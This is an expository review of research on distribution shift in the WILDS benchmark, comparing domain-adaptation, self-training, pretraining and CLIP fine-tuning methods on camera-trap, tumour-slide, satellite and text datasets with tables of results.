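With 50 domains and 505 such features, the extra error is at least 90% of C. More photographs from the same 50 cameras don't help, because useful and misleading features still occur together by coincidence. Randomizing all p features gives an extra error of exactly C, however many domains there are. Randomizing only the misleading features leaves fewer to learn, and once there are enough domains to learn them, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

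These experiments use WILDS data and held-out domains, but not under the same conditions as the 2021 baselines. The camera-trap method needs outlines of the animals, which the benchmark's labels don't include. One of the two Camelyon17 leaderboards bans colour-specific techniques, so the dye method's 90.5% belongs on the other. Both methods also require knowing what to randomize. Pathologists know that dyes vary between hospitals, but nobody has established what changed in FMoW's later African images. Gao and colleagues suggest that future methods might learn suitable augmentations from the training domains.

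### Results from 2025 and 2026

ERM probably remains hard to beat when other methods get the same network, data and tuning. In their 2026 paper introducing the method LADDER, Jiang and colleagues cite recent studies that cast doubt on whether methods like IRM consistently outperform a strong version of ERM. They propose no longer searching for one rule that works in every domain. LADDER trains a separate classifier for each training domain, all using the same features. A second set of features describes the domain's style, such as its lighting or background. When a new domain arrives, LADDER finds the training domains with the most similar style and averages their classifiers' outputs, with weights that fall exponentially as the difference in style grows.

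LADDER's small gain over ERM in FMoW's worst region could be due to chance, and its score there is slightly below that of the 2021 ERM baseline, which used a different network. Unlike ERM, LADDER needs unlabeled images from the new domain to compute its weights. Its camera-trap experiment groups the data by location under the researchers' own protocol, so those results aren't comparable with official WILDS scores.

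Pei and colleagues reported a larger gain on Camelyon17 in 2025, but they quoted the scores of older methods instead of running every method under the same conditions. Crasto and Rolf trained their own ERM baseline for FMoW and beat it by 8.2 points in the worst region, but their best method also used the location of each image, so the gain is better evidence that location information helps than that ERM is weak.

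## Adapting with unlabeled data

A hospital without labelled slides usually has plenty of unlabeled ones, because it scans slides as part of its normal work but pathologists have little time to label them. Unsupervised adaptation uses such unlabeled examples, often from the place where a model will be used, to improve a model trained on labelled data from elsewhere. In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to WILDS and tested seven ways of using them. They found clear gains on only two of the eight datasets, the tumour slides and the land-use images.

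### What the unlabeled data contains

The unlabeled examples come from the training, validation and test domains, and from extra domains with no labeled data. The mix depends on what was available for each dataset and what a developer could realistically obtain.

| Dataset | Training domains | Validation domains | Test domains | Extra domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | – | – | – | 819,120 |
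| Camelyon17 | 1,799,247 | 600,030 | 600,030 | – |
| FMoW | 11,948 | 155,313 | 173,208 | – |
| PovertyMap (one fold) | 181,948 | 24,173 | 55,275 | – |
| GlobalWheat | 5,997 | 2,000 | 8,997 | 42,445 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 4,052,627 | 430,325 | 517,048 | – |
| CivilComments | – | – | – | 1,551,515 |
| Amazon | – | 266,066 | 268,761 | 2,927,841 |

The unlabeled tumour data includes patches from 90 more slides at each of the five hospitals, so a method can adapt to the test hospital's colours. The unlabeled camera-trap photographs come from 3,215 other cameras, none of them among the 48 test cameras. This makes the camera-trap test harder than many real projects, since anyone classifying photographs from a new camera already has those photographs and can use them to adapt the model.

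Unlabeled data from the test domains never includes the test examples. The unlabeled slides from the test hospital are different from the test slides, and none of the places in FMoW's test set appear in the unlabeled images. Some of the later unlabeled FMoW images show places from the training set, so a method has older and newer images of the same place.

The unlabeled data can also have a different mix of classes from the labeled data. Half of the labeled tumor patches contain tumor, but the unlabeled ones are a random sample, and about 95% of the patches on a typical slide are normal. Chemists may have chosen unusual molecules to test in the laboratory, so the untested ones may differ from them in unrecorded ways.

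Sagawa and colleagues left out Py150 because its labels are the next tokens in the code, so code always comes labeled. They left out RxRx1 because unlabeled images are not typically available for its task.

### How the methods work

CORAL, which the first WILDS paper had used to match training domains to one another, here matches the features of labelled examples to those of unlabeled ones. DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) has the same aim but uses a second network, the discriminator, to measure the difference. The discriminator tries to tell from an example's features whether it came from the labelled or the unlabeled data. The main network minimizes

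loss on labelled examples − λ × (discriminator's loss)

so it benefits when the discriminator fails. If training succeeds, the features still predict the answer but no longer reveal where an example came from.

Self-training methods use a model's own predictions as labels. In Pseudo-Label, the model predicts the class of each unlabeled example in a batch, keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and trains on them as if they were correct. Early predictions are mostly wrong, so the weight on the unlabeled examples starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 40% of training:

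weight at step t = λ × min(t / 0.4T, 1)

where T is the total number of steps.

FixMatch also trains the model to give the same answer when an image's appearance changes. It makes two versions of each unlabeled image, one with at most a horizontal flip and one with heavy changes such as to colour, contrast and rotation. The model's prediction on the lightly changed version becomes the label for the heavily changed one.

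Noisy Student also relies on heavy changes but generates its labels much less often:

1. Train a model, the teacher, on the labelled data until it stops improving.
2. Use the teacher to label all the unlabeled data.
3. Train a new model, the student, on both sets, with heavily changed images and with some of its features randomly switched off.
4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

Sagawa and colleagues ran two rounds of this. Their version had no confidence threshold, so the student trained on every label the teacher produced.

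Two further methods pretrain the model on unlabeled data before the usual training on labeled data. For images, SwAV makes several random crops of each image, changes their colors and blurs some of them. It trains the network to assign crops of the same image to the same cluster, with roughly ten times as many clusters as the task has classes. For text, masked language modeling hides 15% of the words or word pieces and trains the model to fill them in.

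### Tuning the methods and checking the code

Sagawa and colleagues used unlabeled data from the test domains where they had it, and from the extra domains for the camera traps and online comments. For each method on each dataset, they tried ten random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the one that scored best on the labeled OOD validation set. For SwAV and masked language modeling, they tuned only the later training on labeled data. The study took more than 600 runs and 7,000 GPU hours.

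The ERM baseline for image classification and poverty mapping was also trained on heavily augmented images, so that a method combining unlabeled data with augmentation would not look better than ERM because of the augmentation alone. The methods that use unlabeled data used about twice as much compute as ERM. Batches were larger than in the first WILDS paper, so the ERM scores differ slightly from those reported there.

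To check their code, the researchers also ran the methods on DomainNet, a standard test in which a model trains on labelled photographs and has to recognise objects in sketches. ERM scored 35.9% on the sketches. FixMatch reached 50.2%, Noisy Student 39.7%, DANN 39.4%, SwAV 38.2% and Pseudo-Label 36.1%. Only CORAL did worse than ERM, at 33.6%.

The check makes a serious programming error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the methods would do as well under the WILDS rules. For DomainNet, the team followed common practice and used labelled sketches from the target domain to choose settings, which a developer without such labels couldn't do.

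### The 2021 results

These are the OOD test scores on the four image datasets where the team used augmentation. Each is an average over three to ten runs, depending on the dataset, and higher is better.

| Method | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM without augmentation | 30.6 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 0.50 |
| ERM | 32.2 | 82.0 | 34.8 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 77.9 | 34.1 | 0.36 |
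| DANN | 31.9 | 68.4 | 34.6 | 0.33 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 67.7 | 33.7 | – |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 71.0 | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 86.7 | 37.8 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 91.4 | 36.3 | 0.45 |

On the tumour slides, augmentation alone raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%. SwAV reached 91.4%, so augmentation accounted for more than half of the total gain. The augmentations include random colour shifts that imitate differences in staining, so part of the gain came from knowing roughly what varies between hospitals. SwAV also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points compared with 7.4 for ERM, which matters to a developer who can't tell a good run from a bad one. Its accuracy at the test hospital was within a point of its 92.3% on patches from the training hospitals.

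Noisy Student's gain of 4.7 points on the slides is barely large enough to rule out chance with ten runs of each method. The other four methods scored below ERM, and Pseudo-Label and DANN also scored below ERM without augmentation.

On FMoW, Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%. No method beat ERM on the camera-trap images. On the poverty-mapping task, every method did worse than ERM, although the unlabeled images came from the test countries.

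For the remaining datasets, the team used no augmentation:

| Method | GlobalWheat | OGB-MolPCBA | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.5 | 28.3 | 66.6 | 54.2 |
| CORAL | – | 26.6 | – | 53.3 |
| DANN | – | 20.4 | – | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 42.7 | 19.7 | 66.9 | 52.3 |
| Noisy Student | 49.3 | 27.5 | – | – |
| Masked language modelling | – | – | 65.7 | 53.9 |

Only Pseudo-Label scored above ERM, and only on the online comments, where it reached 66.9% against ERM's 66.6%. That lead is far smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 2.6 points. ERM's score there is much higher than the 56.0% in the first WILDS paper because the team this time sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally.

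### What true labels would have added

For four datasets, the "unlabeled" examples had labels that Sagawa and colleagues hid. Training with ERM on these examples and their true labels gives a rough upper limit for self-training, which can at best predict all of those labels correctly.

| Dataset | ERM | Best method with unlabeled data | ERM with the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 32.1 | 44.0 |
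| FMoW | 34.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.9 | 56.4 |

On FMoW, Noisy Student closed only a small part of the gap:

(37.8 − 34.8) / (58.7 − 34.8) = 3.0 / 23.9 ≈ 13%

The mixed-to-test comparison, in which worst-region accuracy reached only 48.6%, left open whether the later African images were harder to classify or the model still had too few of them. With 173,208 more labelled images from the test years, worst-region accuracy was 58.7%, about the same as the original model's 58.3% on images from before 2013. So the later images can't be much harder, and the mixed-to-test gap of 16.3 points probably understated the effect of the shift.

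Most of the improvement seems to come from having labels for the later years, because the extra labels raised worst-region accuracy by 23.9 points on the later images but only 4.8 points, from 60.6% to 65.4%, on the early ones. Some of it must also come from having more than three times as many labelled images.

The camera-trap result is more surprising. Labels for the additional photographs raised macro F1 by 11.8 points, even though the photographs came from thousands of cameras that weren't in the test set. The photographs clearly contain useful information about new locations, but the methods couldn't extract it without the labels.

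The true labels added less than 3 points on the two text datasets. On CivilComments, the model trained on nearly seven times as many labelled comments, yet its 69.4% accuracy on the worst group was about the same as the 70.0% that Group DRO had reached by reweighting the original data. On Amazon, labels for 268,761 more reviews by the test reviewers raised 10th-percentile accuracy by 2.2 points. In a separate experiment, 2.9 million labelled reviews by other people raised it by only 0.5 points. Even perfect self-training would therefore have helped little on these datasets. Sagawa and colleagues point out that ERM can do badly on small groups even with a large labelled training set.

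### Why did most methods fail?

The successful methods rely heavily on augmentation, which is well developed for photographs but not for other data. Cropping a photograph of a leopard doesn't change its label, but cropping an image of a wheat field can remove some of the boxes the model has to draw, and removing an atom can change what a molecule does. Without augmentation, the student model in Noisy Student mostly learns to repeat the teacher's answers, including its mistakes. This could explain why Noisy Student gained nothing on wheat and molecules, but not its results on the camera traps or poverty maps, where the team did use augmentation. The poverty maps are also difficult because most of these methods were designed for classification and ordinary colour images, while this task requires predicting a number from eight-channel images.

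Sagawa and colleagues suspect that updating the pseudo-labels in every batch, from the start of training, hurts performance. A model that trains on its own early mistakes may become more confident in them. FixMatch, which updates in every batch, scored 71.0% on the slides, while Noisy Student, which generates pseudo-labels only after the teacher has finished training, scored 86.7%. On DomainNet, however, FixMatch beat Noisy Student by more than 10 points, so early updates aren't always harmful.

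The two methods also differ in how they normalize features. The image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread in the current batch. CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch normalized labeled and unlabeled images together, while Noisy Student and SwAV normalized them separately. The first four did worse than ERM on the slides, and the other two did better. The experiment can't separate the effect of normalization from that of the pseudo-labels' timing, and nobody has shown that normalization caused the difference.

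For the camera traps, the most obvious explanation is that the unlabeled photographs came from the wrong cameras. The original FixMatch experiments used labelled and unlabeled images from the same distribution, whereas here the two sets came from different places. In addition, 108,452 of the 819,120 unlabeled photographs (13%) show species that don't appear in the labelled training and test sets. A self-training method has to either discard each of these photographs or assign it one of the 182 known classes, all of which are wrong. But the poverty maps and product reviews show that unlabeled data from the right domains isn't enough either.

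Tuning was also difficult. On the slides, the methods adapted models to the test hospital, but the team chose the methods' settings by accuracy at the validation hospital. The settings that work best for adapting to the test hospital may not score best at the validation hospital. Sagawa and colleagues suggest also using the unlabeled validation data. For example, a developer could adapt a model to the validation hospital using its unlabeled slides, check the model's predictions against that hospital's labels, and then use the same settings to adapt to the test hospital.

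In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on 14 datasets, including FMoW, Camelyon17 and CivilComments. They normally decided when to stop training by accuracy on held-out source data. Using target labels instead changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Two points is far less than the gap between Noisy Student and true labels on FMoW, though the comparison covers only the effect of tuning the stopping point, not the other settings.

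### When the mix of answers changes

Another problem with the tumour data is that half of the labelled patches contain tumour, compared with about 5% of the unlabeled ones. Sagawa and colleagues mention this difference but don't test it as a cause of failure. If DANN fully succeeds in making the two sets of features indistinguishable, the classifier must flag the same share of patches in both sets. Its error rates on the two sets then add up to at least 45 percentage points, whatever that share is. For example, if it flags 50%, it wrongly flags at least 45% of the unlabeled patches, and if it flags 5%, it misses tumour in at least 45% of the labelled ones.

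In practice, DANN only pushes the features in this direction, so the damage may be smaller. Self-training has a related problem. A model that trains on mostly normal patches tends to classify more patches as normal, which lowers its accuracy on a balanced test.

Garg and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch by varying the class proportions in the target data. They trained more than 30,000 models on 560 pairs of source and target data. When the proportions stayed about the same, adaptation methods often beat ERM. When the proportions changed severely, nearly all the methods did worse than ERM on the image datasets. Noisy Student was the exception, and it was also one of the two methods that beat ERM on the WILDS slides. This fits the idea that mismatched class proportions harmed the other methods on the slides, although Garg and colleagues simulated the changes and didn't use the unlabeled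 WILDS 2.0 patches.

They also tested two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method. The first is to sample all classes equally during training, using the model's predictions as stand-ins for the missing target labels. The second is to estimate the true proportions in the target data and adjust the finished model to match:

new probability of class j = (estimated share of j × old probability of j) / (sum of the same product over all classes)

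Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives a patch a 60% chance of containing tumour, and only 5% of patches at the new hospital do. The corrected chance is

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 7%

The developer can estimate the 5% without labels. If the model flags 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones on held-out source data, and flags 14% of patches at the new hospital, the share p that contains tumour should satisfy

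0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.14

which gives p = 5%. This assumes that the model's error rates are the same at the new hospital, which is unlikely if the staining differs. Garg and colleagues found that the corrections worked fairly well anyway. Under large changes in proportions, they often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points, and they had little effect when the proportions didn't change.

The second correction could lower a model's score on the official WILDS slides, even though it might make the model better for the hospital. It would adjust the model to the unlabeled patches, which are mostly normal, but the benchmark uses a test set in which half the patches contain tumour.

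The study included four methods of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model using unlabeled data from where it is deployed. BN-adapt recomputes the means and variances used in batch normalization. TENT does the same and also adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. Both take little compute, but on their own they can do badly when class proportions change, because a batch with few tumours has different average features even if the staining is identical. With the two corrections, they often outperformed all the other methods under the most extreme changes.

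No method was best everywhere. FixMatch with both corrections did best overall on images, which weakens the impression from 2021 that it is a poor choice for real shifts. But most of the image datasets aren't from WILDS, and Garg and colleagues describe the shift in Camelyon17 as mild compared with the others. On CivilComments, the only text dataset, ordinary ERM with the second correction did best. This is consistent with the 2021 finding that adaptation didn't help on CivilComments, although Garg and colleagues measured average rather than worst-group accuracy.

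### Why pretraining helped on slides but not on camera traps

SwAV did very well on the slides even though it isn't designed to make hospitals look alike. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for how this kind of pretraining, called contrastive, can work. On DomainNet, a classifier predicting which of two domains an image came from was wrong 8% of the time using SwAV's features and 14% of the time using DANN's. Yet with strong augmentation, the two methods were about equally accurate on the target domains, with SwAV at 44.9% and DANN at 45.8%. ERM with the same augmentation scored 37.7%.

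Their simplest example has four images: a sketch and a photograph of a clock, and a sketch and a photograph of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. Random cropping and recolouring can make different images look alike, which connects them. Write ρ for an image's connection to itself, α for the connection between images of the same class in different domains, β for different classes in the same domain, and γ for images that differ in both. Pretraining keeps the strongest patterns in these connections. One pattern treats all four images alike, and the other three have these strengths (the eigenvalues of the matrix of connections):

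- Clocks against butterflies: ρ + α − β − γ
- Sketches against photographs: ρ + β − α − γ
- Clock sketch and butterfly photograph against the other two: ρ + γ − α − β

The last pattern separates clocks from butterflies perfectly among the sketches, so a classifier trained on sketches might rely on it, but the pattern is reversed among the photographs. If α and β are both larger than γ, it is the weakest of the three, and a network that can represent only the two stronger patterns will drop it. The classifier can then use the first pattern, which also works on photographs. The second pattern records the domain separately and does no harm.

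Shen and colleagues estimated these connections by training classifiers to tell augmented images from two groups apart. More errors meant a stronger connection. Across 12 pairs of DomainNet domains, the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in how much better SwAV did on each pair than on the worst pair with the same target. They suggested that weak connections might also explain SwAV's failure on the camera traps.

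*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) tested this suggestion. Qu and Xie first repeated the SwAV comparison with 15 runs on the camera traps and 20 on the slides, without augmentation in the labelled training. On the slides, SwAV raised accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4%, the same final score as in 2021. On the camera traps, it raised macro F1 from 30.4 to 31.2. SwAV had scored 3.2 points below ERM there in 2021, so the newer result suggests that pretraining makes little difference and isn't harmful. Qu and Xie also trained the last layer alone before the whole network, which may have helped.

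They then estimated the connections:

| Dataset | α (same class, different domain) | β (different class, same domain) | γ (both different) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

The slides meet both conditions, but the camera traps meet only one, because β is smaller than γ. Qu and Xie consider this consistent with SwAV's weak result on the camera traps.

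This evidence is thin, because the difference between 0.071 and 0.076 is small and there are only two datasets to compare. Shen and colleagues also mention later work by HaoChen and colleagues, which proves a similar result in a more general setting and requires only that α be larger than γ. The camera traps meet that condition comfortably, with an α/γ of about 1.5, compared with only 1.05 for the slides. On DomainNet, α/γ was by far the more important ratio, and by that measure SwAV should have helped more on the camera traps. A simpler possibility is that the slides differ mainly in colour, which SwAV's augmentations change directly, while cropping and recolouring a photograph doesn't put an animal in front of a new background.

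Qu and Xie's remedy, Connect Later, doesn't depend on which explanation is right. It pretrains a model with general augmentations, then trains it on the labelled data with Gao and colleagues' targeted augmentations, which paste animals onto new backgrounds and vary the two tissue dyes. It beat the best earlier results for the same networks by 0.9 points on the camera traps and 1.1 on the slides. It also worked on two astronomy tasks. Telescopes supply labelled data mostly for near, bright objects, so the targeted augmentation there simulates moving an object further away.

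The gains from adding unlabeled data to targeted augmentation are therefore small. Gao and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 36.5 by pasting animals onto suitable backgrounds, without unlabeled data. That is higher than any method in the 2021 comparison achieved with 819,120 unlabeled photographs. D-GAP and LADDER, the more recent methods that use unlabeled images from the new domain, also gained only a little on the camera traps and FMoW.

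### Using unlabeled data to correct a model's uncertainty

Unlabeled data can also make a model's uncertainty estimates more reliable without making its predictions more accurate. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, such as "ocelot or margay", and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. It uses labeled examples that the model hasn't trained on to decide how large the sets should be. The guarantee fails if the new data comes from a different distribution, so when a biologist uses the model on a new camera, the sets may contain the right species much less than 90% of the time.

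Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, reduce this loss by giving some labelled examples more weight. Ideally, they would compare how badly the model's outputs fit the true answers in the old and new data, but the new data has no labels. They can still calculate how badly the output for each new photograph fits every possible answer, and the true value must lie between the smallest and largest of these. This gives an upper limit on the difference between the promised and actual rates, averaged over all the rates a user could choose, and the method picks the weights that make this limit as low as possible. The limit can be loose, but they find that lowering it narrows the real difference. Their tests include iWildCam. For a conservation project, a longer list of species that usually contains the right one may be more useful than a single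 species named confidently but wrongly, since a person can check the uncertain photographs.

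## Fine-tuning large pretrained models

On the WILDS camera-trap dataset, the highest scores come from models pretrained on far more images than WILDS contains. The 2021 baseline had a macro F1 of 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. By the end of 2022, a large pretrained model had reached 59.9 and 46.0. Both scores rose by more than 12 points, but the gap between them narrowed only from 16.0 points to 13.9.

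### A broader starting point

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on examples of a new task. Most of the 2021 baselines did this, but they started from small models. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were usually pretrained on ImageNet, and DistilBERT on general text. Many later entries start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web and released in 2021. Its training set is so large that it may include images of places that WILDS treats as unseen.

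CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training makes an image's numbers more similar to those of its own caption than to those of other captions. CLIP can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of an ocelot" and picking the closest. This is called zero-shot classification.

Zero-shot CLIP works poorly on camera traps. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured a macro F1 of 15.1 at the WILDS training cameras and 15.5 at the test cameras. The scores are close because CLIP hasn't trained on the labelled photographs from either group. A small gap can therefore mean that a model is equally bad everywhere.

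### What fine-tuning can damage

On ordinary photographs, CLIP starts out much stronger, and fine-tuning can make it less robust. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it on ImageNet, its accuracy there rose from 76.6% to 86.2%. But its average accuracy on five shifted test sets, which include sketches and paintings of the same objects, fell from 73.3% to 68.6%.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation. A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose each input has two measurements, a and b, and the correct answer is 2a + 2b. The model computes

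v × (p × a + q × b)

Pretraining has set p and q to their ideal value of 1, and the new last layer, v, starts at 0. In every training example, b happens to be 0.

- Training only the last layer, called linear probing, moves v to 2. The model then computes 2a + 2b, which is right everywhere.
- Ordinary fine-tuning changes v and p together. With very small steps, v reaches about 1.25 and p about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model gets every training example right. But q stays at 1, because b is always 0 in training. The model computes 2a + 1.25b and is wrong wherever b isn't 0.

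Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Stopping training early doesn't help, because the model is never right in both directions during fine-tuning. The result depends on the pretrained features being good and on the new data including directions the training data doesn't cover.

Their remedy, LP-FT, trains the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when the second stage begins, so nothing else needs to change. With real, imperfect features, the second stage can still improve them, but it changes them much less. Across ten distribution shifts, mostly not from WILDS, these were the average accuracies:

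| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

One of the ten tests used FMoW images, but with a different split from the official one. The models were trained on images from North America and tested for distribution shift on images from Africa and Europe. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.5% on North American images and 32.0% on African and European images, while LP-FT scored 51.8% and 36.8%, respectively.

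The theory may not explain that gain. Under the theory, fine-tuning should change the features of the training region more than those of the new regions, but on FMoW it changed those of the new regions more. The ranking also depended on how Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point. When they used OOD data to choose them, ordinary fine-tuning reached 40.2% and linear probing 37.1%.

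### Averaging with the original model

Wortsman and colleagues' remedy, WiSE-FT, leaves fine-tuning as it is and afterwards averages the new model's weights with the original ones:

final weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × fine-tuned weights

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a useless network. Averaging a fine-tuned model with the original works, apparently because fine-tuning started from the original's weights and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two. Wortsman and colleagues leave open exactly why. The averaged model is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either of the two.

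They recommend α = 0.5 when there is no better information. These are their results on the WILDS splits with a large version of CLIP. For FMoW, the ID score is overall accuracy and the OOD score is accuracy in the worst region.

| Weights | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 15.1 | 15.5 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 52.1 | 39.9 | 73.3 | 46.0 |
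| Average of the two | 55.8 | 46.1 | 73.0 | 49.5 |

Fine-tuning raises CLIP's score on new cameras from 15.5 to 39.9, whereas it made CLIP worse on the shifted ImageNet sets. Averaging the fine-tuned model with the original adds another 6.2 points, even though the original scores only 15.5. Averaging also narrows the gap between ID and OOD scores, from 12.2 points to 9.7 on the camera traps and from 27.3 to 23.5 on FMoW.

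The gain from averaging seems to depend on how a developer chooses α. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used a smaller version of CLIP and chose the α that scored best on ID validation data. Averaging then left the fine-tuned model's camera-trap scores unchanged and did not help on FMoW. The camera-trap scores probably stayed the same because the fully fine-tuned weights did best on familiar cameras, so the procedure picked α = 1, which means no averaging. A different α might still have done better on new cameras.

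### Keeping the pretraining loss

Goyal and colleagues' own method, FLYP, fine-tunes CLIP with the same loss that OpenAI used to train it. They turn each label into a caption, so that a photograph labelled "ocelot" comes with the text "a photo of an ocelot". For each photograph in a batch, the loss is

−log [exp(similarity to its own caption) / Σ exp(similarity to each caption in the batch)]

The method adds the same expression with photographs and captions swapped, and updates both the image and text networks. Ordinary fine-tuning instead discards the text network and trains a standard classifier.

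The next table compares the methods without weight averaging, using the smaller CLIP model and five runs each.

| Method | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| LP-FT | 49.7 | 34.7 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |

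FLYP beats ordinary fine-tuning by 4.1 points on images from cameras seen in training, but by only 0.6 points on images from new cameras, a difference within the margin of error. Its 2.1-point gain in FMoW's worst region is more convincing.

Linear probing did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every measure, whereas in Kumar and colleagues' averages it did better OOD. This fits their condition that the pretrained features must be good, since CLIP learned little about camera-trap or satellite images in pretraining. LP-FT also had less room to improve on ordinary fine-tuning here, because Goyal and colleagues initialized the last layer from CLIP's captions instead of random numbers, so training had less to change from the start.

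Gains on ImageNet did not reliably predict gains on WILDS. On the five shifted ImageNet sets, LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5.7 points and FLYP beat it by 5.4. On images from new camera traps, LP-FT was 0.3 points worse than ordinary fine-tuning and FLYP was 0.6 points better. WiSE-FT improved more consistently, gaining 8.3 points on the shifted ImageNet sets, 6.2 on the camera traps and 3.5 on FMoW.

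Nobody has fully explained why FLYP works. If a batch contains two photographs of ocelots, the loss pushes each one away from the other's caption, although that caption is also correct. Removing this apparent flaw lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a tumour dataset. Training both networks with a standard classification loss lowered the camera-trap scores by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD, so updating the text network isn't the whole explanation.

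### Whether the gap narrowed

Goyal and colleagues also compared a larger FLYP model with weight averaging to the top entries on the WILDS leaderboard in late 2022. The table adds the original baseline.

| Camera-trap model | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, ResNet-50 (2021 baseline) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| ERM, PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| ERM, ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model soup, ViT-L | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
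| FLYP, ViT-L | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

ViT-L is a large vision transformer, and a model soup averages the weights of many fine-tuned models, in this case more than 70. The ID and OOD scores rose by nearly the same amount. The best model still scores about 14 points lower on new cameras, although its OOD score is now 77% of its ID score, up from 66%.

A narrower gap isn't always better for the user. The averaged model of Wortsman and colleagues has a gap of only 9.7 points, but it scores 46.1 at new cameras, about the same as FLYP. Its gap is smaller because it does worse at familiar cameras.

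Without weight averaging, fine-tuning large pretrained models hardly changed the gap on FMoW between overall ID accuracy and worst-region OOD accuracy. The gap was 27.4 points for the 2021 baseline and 27.3 for both FLYP and Wortsman and colleagues' fine-tuned model. Crasto and Rolf's 2025 method reached 55.8% in the worst region, higher than any of these models, but it also used the location of each image.

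*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) penalizes a fine-tuned CLIP model when its predictions on altered images move away from the original model's. On the camera-trap dataset, the paper reports 51.7 ID and 39.3 OOD with the smaller CLIP model, compared with 32.5 and 22.1 for FLYP. But Goyal and colleagues got 52.2 and 35.6 from FLYP with the same kind of model, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gain. The paper also describes a training set of 323 locations, while the official one has 243, so its scores may not be comparable with results on the official data.

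There is no comparable record of progress on product reviews, because the 2025 studies that used Amazon reviews don't report accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile.

### Pathology models and the hospital of origin

Specialist models train on images from one field. Phikon, for example, is an encoder (a network that turns images into features) that trained on about 40 million images of tissue. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, used it on the official Camelyon17 splits. They left Phikon unchanged and trained three classifiers on its features. Two were Gaussian processes, which judge a patch by its similarity to training patches, and the third was a small neural network. They also trained two networks directly on the images. These were the results at the test hospital:

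| Classifier | Input | Accuracy | AUC | Tumour patches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, sampled | Phikon features | 97.3% | 0.992 | 3.1% |
| Gaussian process, approximated | Phikon features | 84.8% | 0.994 | 30.4% |
| Small neural network | Phikon features | 81.1% | 0.956 | 37.7% |
| U-Net | Images | 81.7% | 0.893 | 21.7% |
| ViT-S | Images | 54.8% | 0.651 | 79.8% |

The best result is far above the 2021 baseline's 70.3% and about 6 points above SwAV's 91.4%. But a good encoder isn't enough by itself, since the small network on Phikon's features did no better than a U-Net trained from scratch.

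The two Gaussian processes have almost equal AUCs, 0.992 and 0.994, but their accuracies differ by 12.5 points. The approximated version misses 30.4% of tumour patches at the 50% cut-off. Its high AUC means it still ranks tumour patches above nearly all normal ones, so a lower cut-off might recover much of the difference. The new cut-off might have to be far below 50%, because most of the predicted probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Choosing it would require some labelled slides or a good estimate of how common tumour is.

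Zheng and colleagues ran each Gaussian process five times but each neural network only once, which is risky because results on this dataset vary widely between runs. The sampled version's accuracy barely changed between runs, but every run used the same copy of Phikon, so this doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if the encoder were retrained. They report no in-distribution (ID) scores for Camelyon17, so the size of the remaining gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is unknown.

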